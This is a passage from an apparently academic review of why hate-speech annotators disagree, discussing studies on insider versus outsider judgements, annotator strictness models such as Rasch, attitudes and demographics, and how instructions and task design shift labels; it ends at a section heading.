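In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) looked for posts that insiders judged toxic and outsiders did not, and for the reverse. They recruited 828 annotators in the United States and collected about 40,000 labels on 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three insiders and three outsiders rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

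Suvarna and colleagues use "missed harm" for posts that insiders label toxic and outsiders do not, and "amplified harm" for posts that outsiders label toxic and insiders do not. Both terms are accurate only if the insiders are right.

Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Overall, amplified harm, where only outsiders saw harm, was more common than missed harm, where only insiders did. If insiders were simply better at spotting hidden prejudice, most of the disagreements should have been missed harm. Posts about Asian people were the clear exception, with more missed harm than amplified harm. The two were roughly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

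As in CREHate, part of this disagreement is ordinary variation between small panels. Agreement between individual annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, and about 40 per cent of the posts counted as toxic. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that two panels drawn from the same pool would reach opposite majorities on about a fifth of posts. Group membership may therefore explain only a modest part of the 27.5 per cent disagreement.

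The direction of the disagreements is more informative, because chance alone would produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm. The excess of amplified harm suggests that outsiders were stricter on posts about several groups. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about some of these groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate the harm. Outsiders may also have been cautious because they had to guess how harmful a comment was to a named community, while insiders could answer from their own reactions.

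Naming the community probably also made the task easier for outsiders. One post in the Asian category talks only about keeping "them" from coming here, and a reader who saw only the post would have to infer who "they" are. When the question names the group, annotators don't have to make that inference, so familiarity with the community matters less.

The posts in *ModelCitizens* came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. These may contain fewer of the allusions that insiders are best able to recognize. So *ModelCitizens* is good evidence that outsiders don't always under-report harm, but weaker evidence about what they would miss in posts written by people.

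Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether a surrounding conversation changes the labels. For each of 2,520 posts, they had the language model GPT-4o write two conversations around the post, one hostile and one benign, each with an earlier comment and a reply. In a benign version, for example, someone might quote the post as a common misconception. Insiders checked whether the conversations were realistic, and the 4,302 that passed make up the rest of the dataset.

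| Posts about | More common kind of disagreement | Disagreement after adding conversation | Labels moved toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | Missed harm | Fell | Non-toxic |
| Black people | Amplified harm | Fell | Toxic |
| Women | Amplified harm | Rose | Toxic |
| Jewish and LGBTQ+ people | Amplified harm | Rose | Non-toxic |
| Muslim people | Roughly balanced | Rose | Toxic |
| Latino and Mexican people | Roughly balanced | Rose | Non-toxic |

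With more context, disagreement between the two groups of annotators rose for six of the eight targeted groups, whereas the background on hate terms had brought annotators together in the experiment described earlier. The rise came mainly from an average increase in missed harm, although amplified harm remained more common overall. Missed harm fell for posts about Asian and LGBTQ+ people.

A glossary tells outsiders what a term means, while a conversation gives everyone more text to interpret, which insiders and outsiders can also read differently. Perhaps a benign conversation reassured outsiders more than insiders, or insiders noticed hostility that outsiders missed in a reply. The results combine the hostile and benign versions of the conversation, so it is hard to tell which happened.

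### Wording and the annotator's race

If familiarity matters, annotators who belong to the targeted group should respond to different wording than those who don't. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for such differences in 44,813 annotation records for comments about people of colour, drawn from the large social media dataset Measuring Hate Speech. White annotators supplied about three quarters of the records.

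Their method represents each comment as a list of 62 numbers, *x*, derived from the meanings of its words. It then fits a regression:

score = α + β·*x* + γ*m* + δ·(*xm*) + error

Here *m* indicates whether the annotator is White or a person of colour. The coefficients β describe how wording relates to the hate speech score for all annotators, γ is the overall difference between the two groups, and δ describes how the relationship between wording and score differs between them.

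The scores of White annotators and annotators of colour mostly followed the same pattern, with slurs, calls for killing and comparisons to vermin linked to high scores in both groups. The differences captured by δ explained only 1.9 per cent of the variation that remained after accounting for this shared pattern and the overall group difference. Words about physical attack, words about disease and talk about racism were more strongly linked to higher scores among White annotators, while emotional language about race and Spanish words such as *barrio* were more strongly linked to higher scores among annotators of colour. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki suggest that White annotators respond more to overt hostility and annotators of colour to material that depends on context.

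This is only tentative support for the familiarity explanation, because the word groups depend on which word vectors are used. When Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with a different set, they again found a statistical difference between the groups, but the words associated with it changed considerably. They recommend treating such results as a source of hypotheses.

More seriously, the scores do not appear to be the annotators' own labels. In a discussion of Hugging Face's *hatespeech 3-class column*, one of the dataset's makers explains that the hate speech score combines the ten ratings each person gave a comment and adjusts for that person's strictness. One comment's score, for example, pools 40 ratings from four people. If two were White and two were people of colour, the comment would enter the regression four times with the same score. A difference between the groups would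 then reflect which comments each group received, and could not show that they reacted differently to the same wording.

The analysis therefore doesn't establish which wording leads White annotators or annotators of colour to apply the hate label. Someone could redo it properly, because Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists the individual ratings as alternative outcomes, and other researchers have already used item response models to examine how sensitive annotators are to their own identity.

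### Disagreement within a community

Even where insiders and outsiders differ on average, an individual insider may not be typical of the group. *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study by the psychologist Joel Martinez in which Black, Latino and White Americans rated how racist anti-immigrant tweets were. The tweets ranged from calls for violence to coded political language. Participants rated each tweet several times, which allowed Martinez to exclude those who answered inconsistently. This left 306 participants.

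White participants gave lower ratings on average, as earlier research would predict. But people within each racial category disagreed as much as the participants did overall. People in the same category also ranked the tweets differently, so differences in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. A second study with 301 people gave the same results. Not all the participants were targets of anti-immigrant tweets, though, so the three racial categories don't neatly separate members of the targeted group from everyone else.

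*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), is the most direct challenge to relying on insiders. They studied reclaimed slurs, words once used only to demean a group that some of its members now use with pride or affection. LGBTQIA+ annotators labelled 100 posts containing the f-word, Black annotators labelled 100 containing the n-word, and women labelled 100 containing the b-word.

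Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over seven questions about each post, was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and 0.06 for the n-word. These averages include some very difficult questions, such as which kind of reclamation a post displayed, and an optional question that many annotators skipped. The two questions closest to a hate label asked whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first if its author was an insider and then if the author was an outsider.

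| Slur | Annotators | Would report if author is an insider | Would report if author is an outsider | Alpha, insider author | Alpha, outsider author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 6 | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 9 | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| n-word | 6 | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Annotators were about twice as likely to report n-word posts when they imagined an outsider writing them. Yet even with the author's identity specified this way, they agreed on these posts slightly less than chance would predict.

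Missing context explains some of the disagreement. One annotator read a joke about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another person thought it was nonsense. Some f-word posts used the word as British slang for cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog.

Differences in personal history also came up in Chance and colleagues' seven interviews. One trans interviewee, whom the study counted as an insider, considered the f-word outgroup language because, in their view, mainly cisgender gay men had reclaimed it. Others had grown up with slurs in another language or country, so the effects of country described earlier can also create differences within a community.

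The sample was small and self-selected. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people in AI research. Of 54 people who completed a screening survey, 21 finished the task, and none received training. The paper reports six f-word and nine b-word annotators in one passage and the reverse in another. Its table contains 600 answers for the f-word and 900 for the b-word on most questions, which confirms six and nine. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show whether insiders agree less with one another than outsiders would.

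Slurs are also ambiguous rather than implicit discrimination, because the offensive word is visible and the annotator has to decide whether this use of it is hostile. In the question about watermelon, the words are harmless and the annotator has to supply the stereotype. Insiders might agree more about posts like that than about slurs. In the workshops of Gunturi and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement on microaggressions reached 0.77, but participants had discussed examples together first, which must account for part of that figure.

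Chance and colleagues also compared their annotators with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity. For each post, they calculated the difference between the tool's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who would report it. For posts containing the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators imagined an insider author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. In effect, the tool scored these posts as though outsiders had written them, and none scored below 0.40. For the f-word, the differences were almost equal (0.31 for insiders and 0.30 for outsiders). For the b-word, the tool's scores were slightly closer to the judgements about insider authors (0.18 against 0.22).

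A score from such a tool isn't necessarily an estimate of how many annotators would report a post, so the sizes of these differences are hard to interpret. But the comparison does illustrate the risk that a system which ignores who is speaking will suppress Black users' ordinary conversation, even though Black annotators disagree about individual posts.

### What recruiting insiders gains and costs

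The best reason to recruit insiders is that they can offer interpretations nobody else on the team would think of. A majority vote often discards these interpretations, as it does local knowledge. Asking insiders to explain their labels makes better use of what they know, because the team can check an explanation such as "this is an old stereotype" and share it with other annotators. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) asks annotators to write a rationale and rate how relevant their own identity or experience felt to the post.

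It is also especially important to ask insiders whether a post hurts people like them. Outsiders can only estimate this harm, and *ModelCitizens* suggests that they can overestimate as well as underestimate it. Recruiting insiders may therefore prevent harmless posts about a group from being labeled hostile, as well as reveal hostile posts that outsiders miss.

Three annotators from the targeted group cannot speak for the whole community. A team that wants to know what a community thinks needs many members of different ages, politics and backgrounds, and should expect them to disagree.

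The work can also be hard on insiders, who have to read abuse of their own group. In a small group, the same few people may have to read a great deal of it. *Intergroup Perceptions of Discrimination* cites research linking repeated experiences of discrimination to depressive symptoms, anxiety and raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol. That research concerns discrimination in people's own lives, so it is only indirect evidence about paid annotation.

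Projects try to limit the harm. Suvarna and colleagues gave annotators content warnings and a guide to mental health resources, and paid at least $16 an hour for sessions of about 25 minutes. Gunturi and colleagues set no deadline and let participants leave at any time. Chance and colleagues allowed about two weeks for the task and encouraged breaks. These measures can also affect the labels, because if the insiders who find the material most upsetting are the most likely to stop, the dataset will over-represent the judgments of those who can tolerate it.

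## Annotators' attitudes and strictness

Two annotators can understand a post the same way but label it differently because they disagree about how bad a post must be to count as discriminatory. For example, nobody needs local knowledge to understand "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". One annotator will call it racist, while another may find it unpleasant but keep "racist" for something worse.

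Even annotators with similar backgrounds can differ widely in strictness. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators labeled the same 3,000 Italian comments about immigration. The most lenient annotator called 379 of them racist, and the strictest called 1,575 racist.

### Beliefs about racism, free speech and politics

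Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, investigated which beliefs might explain such differences. In two online studies, Americans rated how offensive and how racist posts were. The researchers deliberately left both words undefined, so participants had to apply their own standards.

In the first study, 641 participants all rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people without using slurs, including the one about doctors and another with the question "Where is white history month?" Five were harmless messages in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five were harmless messages with swear words. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. For racist beliefs, for example, they said how far they agreed that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United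 States.

The table gives correlations between participants' characteristics and their average ratings. A dash means that the study found no significant correlation.

| Characteristic | Racism ratings, anti-Black posts | Racism ratings, African American English | Offensiveness ratings, swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
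| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Racist beliefs had the strongest relationship with ratings of the anti-Black posts. Participants with more racist beliefs tended to find these posts less racist, and the correlation of −0.57 means that such beliefs account for about a third of the variation in those ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Participants' race mattered less. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found them.

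The characteristics in the table overlap considerably. Conservatives scored much higher on racist beliefs (correlation 0.70), and so did people who supported the freedom to say offensive things (0.57). A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that, among participants with equal scores for racist beliefs, the correlation for conservative politics would shrink from −0.44 to about −0.06, and the one for free speech from −0.47 to about −0.21. Politics therefore seems to matter here mainly because it is correlated with beliefs about race.

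Part of the link between racist beliefs and ratings is close to true by definition. One of the five posts argues that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who thinks discrimination is no longer a problem probably agrees, and people rarely call their own opinions racist. Such a person may rate the post as less racist because they think it demeans nobody, rather than because they are lenient. Sap and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought each post implied, so the results can't fully separate strictness from interpretation.

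Conservative participants were more lenient than liberal ones about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing. They were also slightly more likely to call African American English racist, perhaps because they associated the dialect with Black people and regarded any allusion to race as racist. That effect was tiny in the first study, where racist beliefs explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in these ratings.

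The second study was closer to the way teams usually build datasets. It had 173 participants and 571 posts, and two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive. But politics, race and gender had no significant relationship with these ratings. The study had a smaller sample and only one question per attitude, which makes weak relationships harder to detect. Some posts also contained slurs, which leave less room for disagreement.

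The second study found clearer differences for African American English than the first. Conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist, especially when they contained a reclaimed form of the n-word. Since many of the posts in this study also contained swear words or slurs, conservatives may have been reacting to those as well as to the dialect. Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how they rated African American English in either study.

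### How to estimate strictness

If everyone labels the same posts, we can compare strictness by counting how often each person applies the label. In most datasets, though, annotators see different posts. Someone with many positive labels may be strict, or may simply have received nastier posts. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for test scores, can separate these two explanations. In its simplest form, the probability that an annotator applies the label is

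P(label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h + s)))

where *h* is the post's hatefulness and *s* is the annotator's strictness. When they add up to zero, the annotator is equally likely to apply the label or not.

Suppose a post has *h* = 0.5. An annotator with *s* = 1 applies the label with probability 0.82, and one with *s* = −1.5 does so with probability 0.27. For a much more hateful post, with *h* = 4, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.92. Strictness therefore matters most for borderline posts, which probably include many cases of implicit discrimination.

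Nobody can observe *h* or *s* directly, so researchers have to estimate both from the labels. Say that annotators A and B have labelled the same posts. For any one post, the model gives

P(only A applies the label) / P(only B applies the label) = exp(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

The post's hatefulness cancels out, so the comparison doesn't depend on how hateful the shared posts are. If 61 posts got the label only from A and 5 got it only from B, the ratio is 12.2, and A's strictness exceeds B's by about 2.5, which is the gap between the two annotators in the example above. Researchers can also compare annotators who share no posts, as long as a chain of other annotators connects them.

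Estimates of strictness can then correct the scores of posts. For example, if two posts each have three annotators, two of whom apply the label, majority voting treats the posts alike. But if the first post's annotators all have *s* = 1 and the second's all have *s* = −1.5, the best estimates of *h* are about −0.3 and 2.2. By these estimates, the second post is much more hateful, because two of its annotators applied the label despite being lenient.

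### Ten questions about each comment

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used an extended version of this model to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus at the University of California, Berkeley. The corpus contains 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with about four annotators per comment. Annotators indicated which groups, if any, a comment targeted and answered ten questions about it, mostly on five-point scales.

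The model estimates a difficulty for each question. The higher the difficulty, the more hateful a comment has to be before annotators choose the harsher answers.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the sentiment negative? | −2.62 |
| Is it disrespectful to the group? | −2.26 |
| Does it attack or defend the group? | −1.10 |
| Is it insulting? | −0.94 |
| Does it present the group as inferior? | −0.51 |
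| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 |
| Is it humiliating? | 0.63 |
| Is it hate speech, by a given definition? | 0.86 |
| Does it call for violence? | 2.22 |
| Does it call for mass killing? | 3.11 |

This many-facet Rasch model has the form

log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the log odds that an annotator chooses answer *k* over the next milder answer. On the right, θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is the question's difficulty, τ<sub>k</sub> reflects how rarely annotators move up to answer *k*, and α is the annotator's "severity". That name is confusing because the model subtracts α, so annotators with high severity give milder answers. Strictness as used here is −α. For a single yes-or-no question with δ and τ set to zero, the formula reduces to the simple one.

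The result is a continuous score instead of a yes or no. The comment "They are arabs. Do you need any other explanations?" scores 0.90, although the writer never says what is supposed to be wrong with Arabs. A comment that openly insults immigrants for not learning the language scores only a little higher, at 1.18.

Asking annotators several questions about a comment can also reveal differences that a single hate-speech label would hide. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a comment claiming that men have to be funny to attract women, whereas "Girls don't need to be funny to have sex." Women found it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both generally agreed that it didn't meet the definition of hate speech.

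To make annotators comparable, Kennedy and colleagues gave each one 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set of 80. Each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings, and the overlaps connected all annotators in one network. The team also reduced differences in knowledge by underlining known slurs and showing a note about the group each might target. This helps with unfamiliar slurs, but not with a comment like the one about Arabs, which contains no slurs.

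The model allows annotators to disagree with each other, as long as each one is consistent. Kennedy and colleagues removed people who answered too erratically or too uniformly, as well as those who rarely noticed that a comment targeted a group. These and other checks, such as whether people were in the United States, reduced the pool from 11,143 annotators to 7,619.

### Strictness that depends on the target

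The model gives each annotator one level of strictness for all comments. But an annotator might be strict about comments on Black people and lenient about comments on White people. Researchers call this differential rater functioning, and they test for it by checking whether an annotator's strictness changes with the kind of comment.

Sachdeva and colleagues, two of whom helped make the corpus, fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting White people. They kept the difficulty of the questions fixed so that both sets of estimates were on the same scale. For each of 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds of comment, they subtracted one severity estimate from the other to get the annotator's "lean".

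The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for White annotators. For a typical Black annotator, the odds of choosing a harsher answer were 1.42 times as high for a comment about Black people as for an equally hateful comment about White people. An even chance of choosing the harsher answer for the comment about White people would become a chance of about 59 per cent for the comment about Black people. For a typical White annotator the ratio was 0.97, which is almost equal treatment. Liberals, women, and queer and non-religious annotators also leaned more towards strictness about comments targeting Black people than conservatives, men, and straight and Christian annotators did.

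A second test covered eight racial categories at once. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly stricter about comments targeting their own group. Latino annotators were not, even though the corpus contains many of their ratings.

These are group tendencies. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested annotators individually, most had no statistically significant lean. But each person had rated only 26 comments, and fewer about any one group, so the test could detect only large leans.

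A lean compares the same person's strictness about two groups, so a Black annotator can be more lenient than a White annotator overall and still be strictest about comments targeting Black people. The results are therefore compatible with *ModelCitizens*, where outsiders more often saw harm that insiders did not, including in posts about Black people. The tasks also differed, since outsiders in *ModelCitizens* had to guess how harmful a post was to someone else's community.

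If some annotators label more strictly than others, that doesn't show whose judgement is better. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for this reason, though they recommend training majority-group annotators to be as sensitive as minority annotators. That recommendation relies on the view that lived experience makes minority annotators better judges, which their model doesn't test.

### Annotators who rank posts differently

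Even a model with a separate strictness for each target group assumes that annotators agree on which of two comments about a group is worse. Cucco and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model sorts annotators into clusters, each with its own scale of racism severity, and works out from the labels how many clusters there should be. Within a cluster, the probability that annotator *j* calls comment *i* racist is

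P = Φ(λ<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub> − γ<sub>j</sub>)

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the comment's severity on that cluster's scale and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. The threshold γ<sub>j</sub> measures leniency, and λ<sub>j</sub> measures how closely the annotator's labels follow the cluster's scale. Two annotators in the first cluster, for example, had the same λ but thresholds of 0.03 and 2.03. For a comment of average severity, the first would say "racist" about 49 per cent of the time and the second about 2 per cent.

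The model grouped the annotators into two clusters, one of six and one of four. Both contained strict and lenient people, so strictness alone doesn't explain the split. The clusters' severity scales had a correlation of 0.60, so they ranked many comments similarly but differed on a good number. Annotators in both clusters considered comments with offensive language and stereotypes racist, and accepted neutral comments about the news. The two clusters disagreed more about opinionated political comments, where hostility is often implicit.

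If one annotator thinks comment X is worse than comment Y and another thinks the reverse, adjusting for strictness cannot remove the disagreement, because making either annotator stricter leaves their order unchanged. Joel Martinez's study also found that people ranked anti-immigrant tweets differently. But with only ten annotators, who had similar backgrounds, it is hard to know whether the two clusters reflect wider points of view or just the habits of these particular people.

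### Implications that nearly everyone misses

All these models compare annotators only with one another. In the simple Rasch model, adding 1 to everyone's strictness and subtracting 1 from every post's hatefulness doesn't change any of the predicted probabilities. So the labels can't show whether annotators as a whole are too strict or too lenient.

A similar problem arises when nearly all annotators miss an implication. Suppose ten annotators who know little about Iran label the tweet asking clerics what colour of rope they prefer. If nine take it for an odd but polite question, the model places it low on the scale, as it would a harmless tweet, and no one could detect the error from the labels alone.

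The one annotator who recognised the call for a hanging looks unreliable, because they applied the label to a post that seems harmless. If this happens often, a check for erratic answers may remove the best-informed person from the dataset. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can agree reliably on a biased judgement. They call their scores "debiased", meaning that the model has removed differences in strictness between annotators, but errors that annotators share remain.

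Their procedure partly protects the score when only some annotators miss the implication. People who saw no target group in a comment skipped nearly all the remaining questions, so the score comes mainly from those who noticed one. But if nobody notices the target, there are almost no answers to calculate a score from, and a team would have to learn about the implication from something other than the labels.

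### Predicting labels from an annotator's background

Estimating someone's strictness requires several labels from that person. It would be easier to predict their labels from their age, gender, race and education. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn to do this. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 annotators in the United States. The annotators had rated how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a conversation with a chatbot was safe. None of the tasks dealt specifically with implicit discrimination, though the offensiveness task comes close.

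Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict the rating a particular annotator gave a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's background, an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, or both.

When the training data included other ratings by the same annotator, knowing the annotator's background improved predictions a little, and knowing the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID alone. For annotators with no ratings in the training data, background made almost no difference.

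The small gain for familiar annotators came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. For example, the offensiveness dataset had only one Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so this description was enough to identify him. For common profiles, such as White women in their fifties with a college degree, adding background information brought no consistent gain. The model had evidently learned how certain individuals rate texts, but very little about how groups do.

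Background may still be informative despite one model's failure. For the test on new people, the offensiveness training data included only 183 annotators, which is few for learning weak group patterns. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier project that found background more useful than ID numbers.

However, statistical studies of annotators' ratings suggest that the effect is usually small. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examined ten datasets and found that annotators' background characteristics explained between 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of the variation in labels. Differences between the texts explained up to 70 per cent.

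More detailed information about people can help explain their responses. In *iNews* (2025), a study of emotional reactions to news, the content alone explained 13.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly people reacted. Adding detailed personal characteristics raised this to 28.6 per cent, while a model that used each person's individual identity instead reached 31.7 per cent. The results in *Annotators with Attitudes* also suggest that beliefs about the subject of a post are more informative than demographics. But the correlations in that paper are with each person's average over five posts, which is easier to predict than a single label.

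Group averages can still differ. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports how 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Orlikowski and colleagues used these ratings as their offensiveness dataset. Black annotators' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White annotators' after adjustment for age and gender. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.49 points higher than those aged 25 to 29.

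A difference of 0.29 points may be of very little use for predicting an individual's rating. Suppose two equally large groups differ by that much on average, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. Group membership then explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the group with the higher average would give the higher rating only about 58 per cent of the time. Yet with a thousand people in each group, the difference would be more than six times its standard error, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

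The ecological fallacy is the assumption that an individual will behave like the average member of their group. Orlikowski and some of the same colleagues had warned about it in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), where background characteristics again added nothing to what a model could learn from annotators' IDs.

Small differences between groups can still affect gold labels, because majority voting amplifies them. For example, five Black annotators might each have an even chance of applying the label to a comment about White people. If all five have the median lean that Sachdeva and colleagues found, each has about a 59 per cent chance of applying it to an equally hateful comment about Black people. If they decide independently, the chance that the majority applies the label rises from 50 per cent for the first comment to about 66 per cent for the second.

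## Instructions and the design of the labelling task

The same people may agree closely or hardly at all about the same posts, depending on their instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that teams should decide in advance whether they want descriptive or prescriptive labels. Descriptive labels give people's own judgements and so record a range of opinion, while prescriptive labels should show how one written rule applies to each post.

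### Own judgement or a given rule

A researcher studying whether men and women judge sexist jokes differently needs descriptive labels. When a platform removes posts under a published policy, the decision shouldn't depend on who reviews the post, so the platform needs prescriptive labels.

If two annotators apply the same rule and disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the team can fix either problem. If they are giving their own opinions, both answers may be correct. Wang and colleagues add that a single gold label makes sense for prescriptive annotation but defeats the purpose of descriptive annotation.

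Both approaches are difficult. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a team needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post to represent a population's opinions. Written rules never cover every post, even when they are as long as Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which ran to 300 pages in 2021. Many teams give annotators only a brief definition, and the annotators fill the gaps with their own opinions. The resulting labels are neither a good survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a policy.

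Röttger and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same judgement with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa in the table measures agreement within a group of annotators, corrected for chance.

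| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines made a very large difference, but the short definition made none. The third group disagreed about mostly the same tweets as the first, which suggests that people with little guidance rely on their own views.

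The guidelines mainly got people to label the same tweets hateful. They don't seem to have changed much how often people used that label overall. If "hateful" was the rarer answer in every group, it made up about 17 per cent of labels with the guidelines and 20 per cent without them, by a rough calculation from these figures.

The tweets came from a general collection of hateful and offensive posts, so it is unclear whether guidelines would help as much with implicit discrimination. A rule about slurs is fairly easy to apply uniformly, but a rule about implied meaning has to specify how far annotators may go beyond the words, and two people could follow it faithfully and still infer different things.

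### What a definition changes

An earlier experiment had also found that a definition alone does little to improve agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, collected German tweets about the refugee crisis using hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome and had 56 people judge 20 of them. Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. All participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was.

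Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The researchers, who knew the published definitions well, reached only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of these tweets.

But the definition did change opinions about banning. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6 per cent of the tweets, compared with 17.6 per cent for those who didn't. They called a smaller share hate speech (32.6 against 40.3 per cent), though chance could explain that difference. In all but 18 of 500 cases, they also gave the same answer when asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition.

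A simpler explanation may be that anyone who decided that a tweet matched the definition, which listed what Twitter forbids, had little reason to say that Twitter should keep the tweet. Without the list, many participants evidently thought some hate speech should stay online.

A definition can affect labels more if it changes what annotators look for. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for several kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For "linguistic bias", one group read a definition about slanted word choice, another read one about grammar that manipulates who seems responsible for an action, and a third read one about demeaning labels. The groups' average ratings for the same 300 articles were 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97, respectively.

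Lengthening a definition with more explanation and examples of the same idea slightly changed the ratings of linguistic bias but had no significant effect on ratings of the other three kinds. Agreement between annotators was only slightly higher with the long versions (alpha was 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the short ones). The detailed guidelines in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues may have worked better because they helped annotators decide between categories. But labelling a tweet as hateful or not is also a simpler task than rating a whole article.

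The definitions behind *Social Bias Frames* and *Latent Hatred* differ in a similar way, though news bias isn't the same as hate speech. Wessel and colleagues also found that their three definitions explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias. Changing the definition can therefore shift the average rating without resolving many disagreements about individual texts.

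### The question and the screen

The way a team asks about a rule matters even if the rule stays the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of 2,000 online comments from two sets of crowd workers, with 20 people per comment in each set. One set marked whether a comment had any of three features, without knowing that a rule prohibited them. The other set read the rule and judged whether the comment broke it. If someone in the first set marked at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a judgement that the comment broke the rule.

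This method produced more violations than asking about violations directly, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for comments. Mistakes could explain some of the gap, because three questions give people three chances to tick something by accident. However, in similar experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues with photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, people who judged violations were less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Perhaps people hesitate to declare that someone has broken a rule. If so, asking "does this post demean women?" will produce more positive labels than asking "does this post break the rule against demeaning women?"

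The arrangement of questions on the screen also affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 Americans labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They all used the same definitions, but each was randomly assigned one of five layouts. Annotators who saw both labels on a single screen, and could tick either or both, labelled 26.8 per cent of tweets as hate speech. The figure was 33.5 per cent among those who went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language.

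One possible reason is that annotators who could tick "offensive" felt that label was enough for a nasty tweet, whereas those who saw only the hate speech question had no milder label to choose. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is the most common design, since it requires the fewest clicks.

Teams also choose how much expertise to look for in annotators. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared amateurs from a crowdsourcing site with experts, who were feminist and anti-racist activists. The experts were less likely to apply the hate speech label. The trained research assistants for *Latent Hatred* also used the label less often than the crowd workers did. People who know the subject may use the term more narrowly. But activists also differ from crowd workers in their politics and motivation, so Waseem's comparison can't isolate the effect of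 expertise.

### The Knin cartoon

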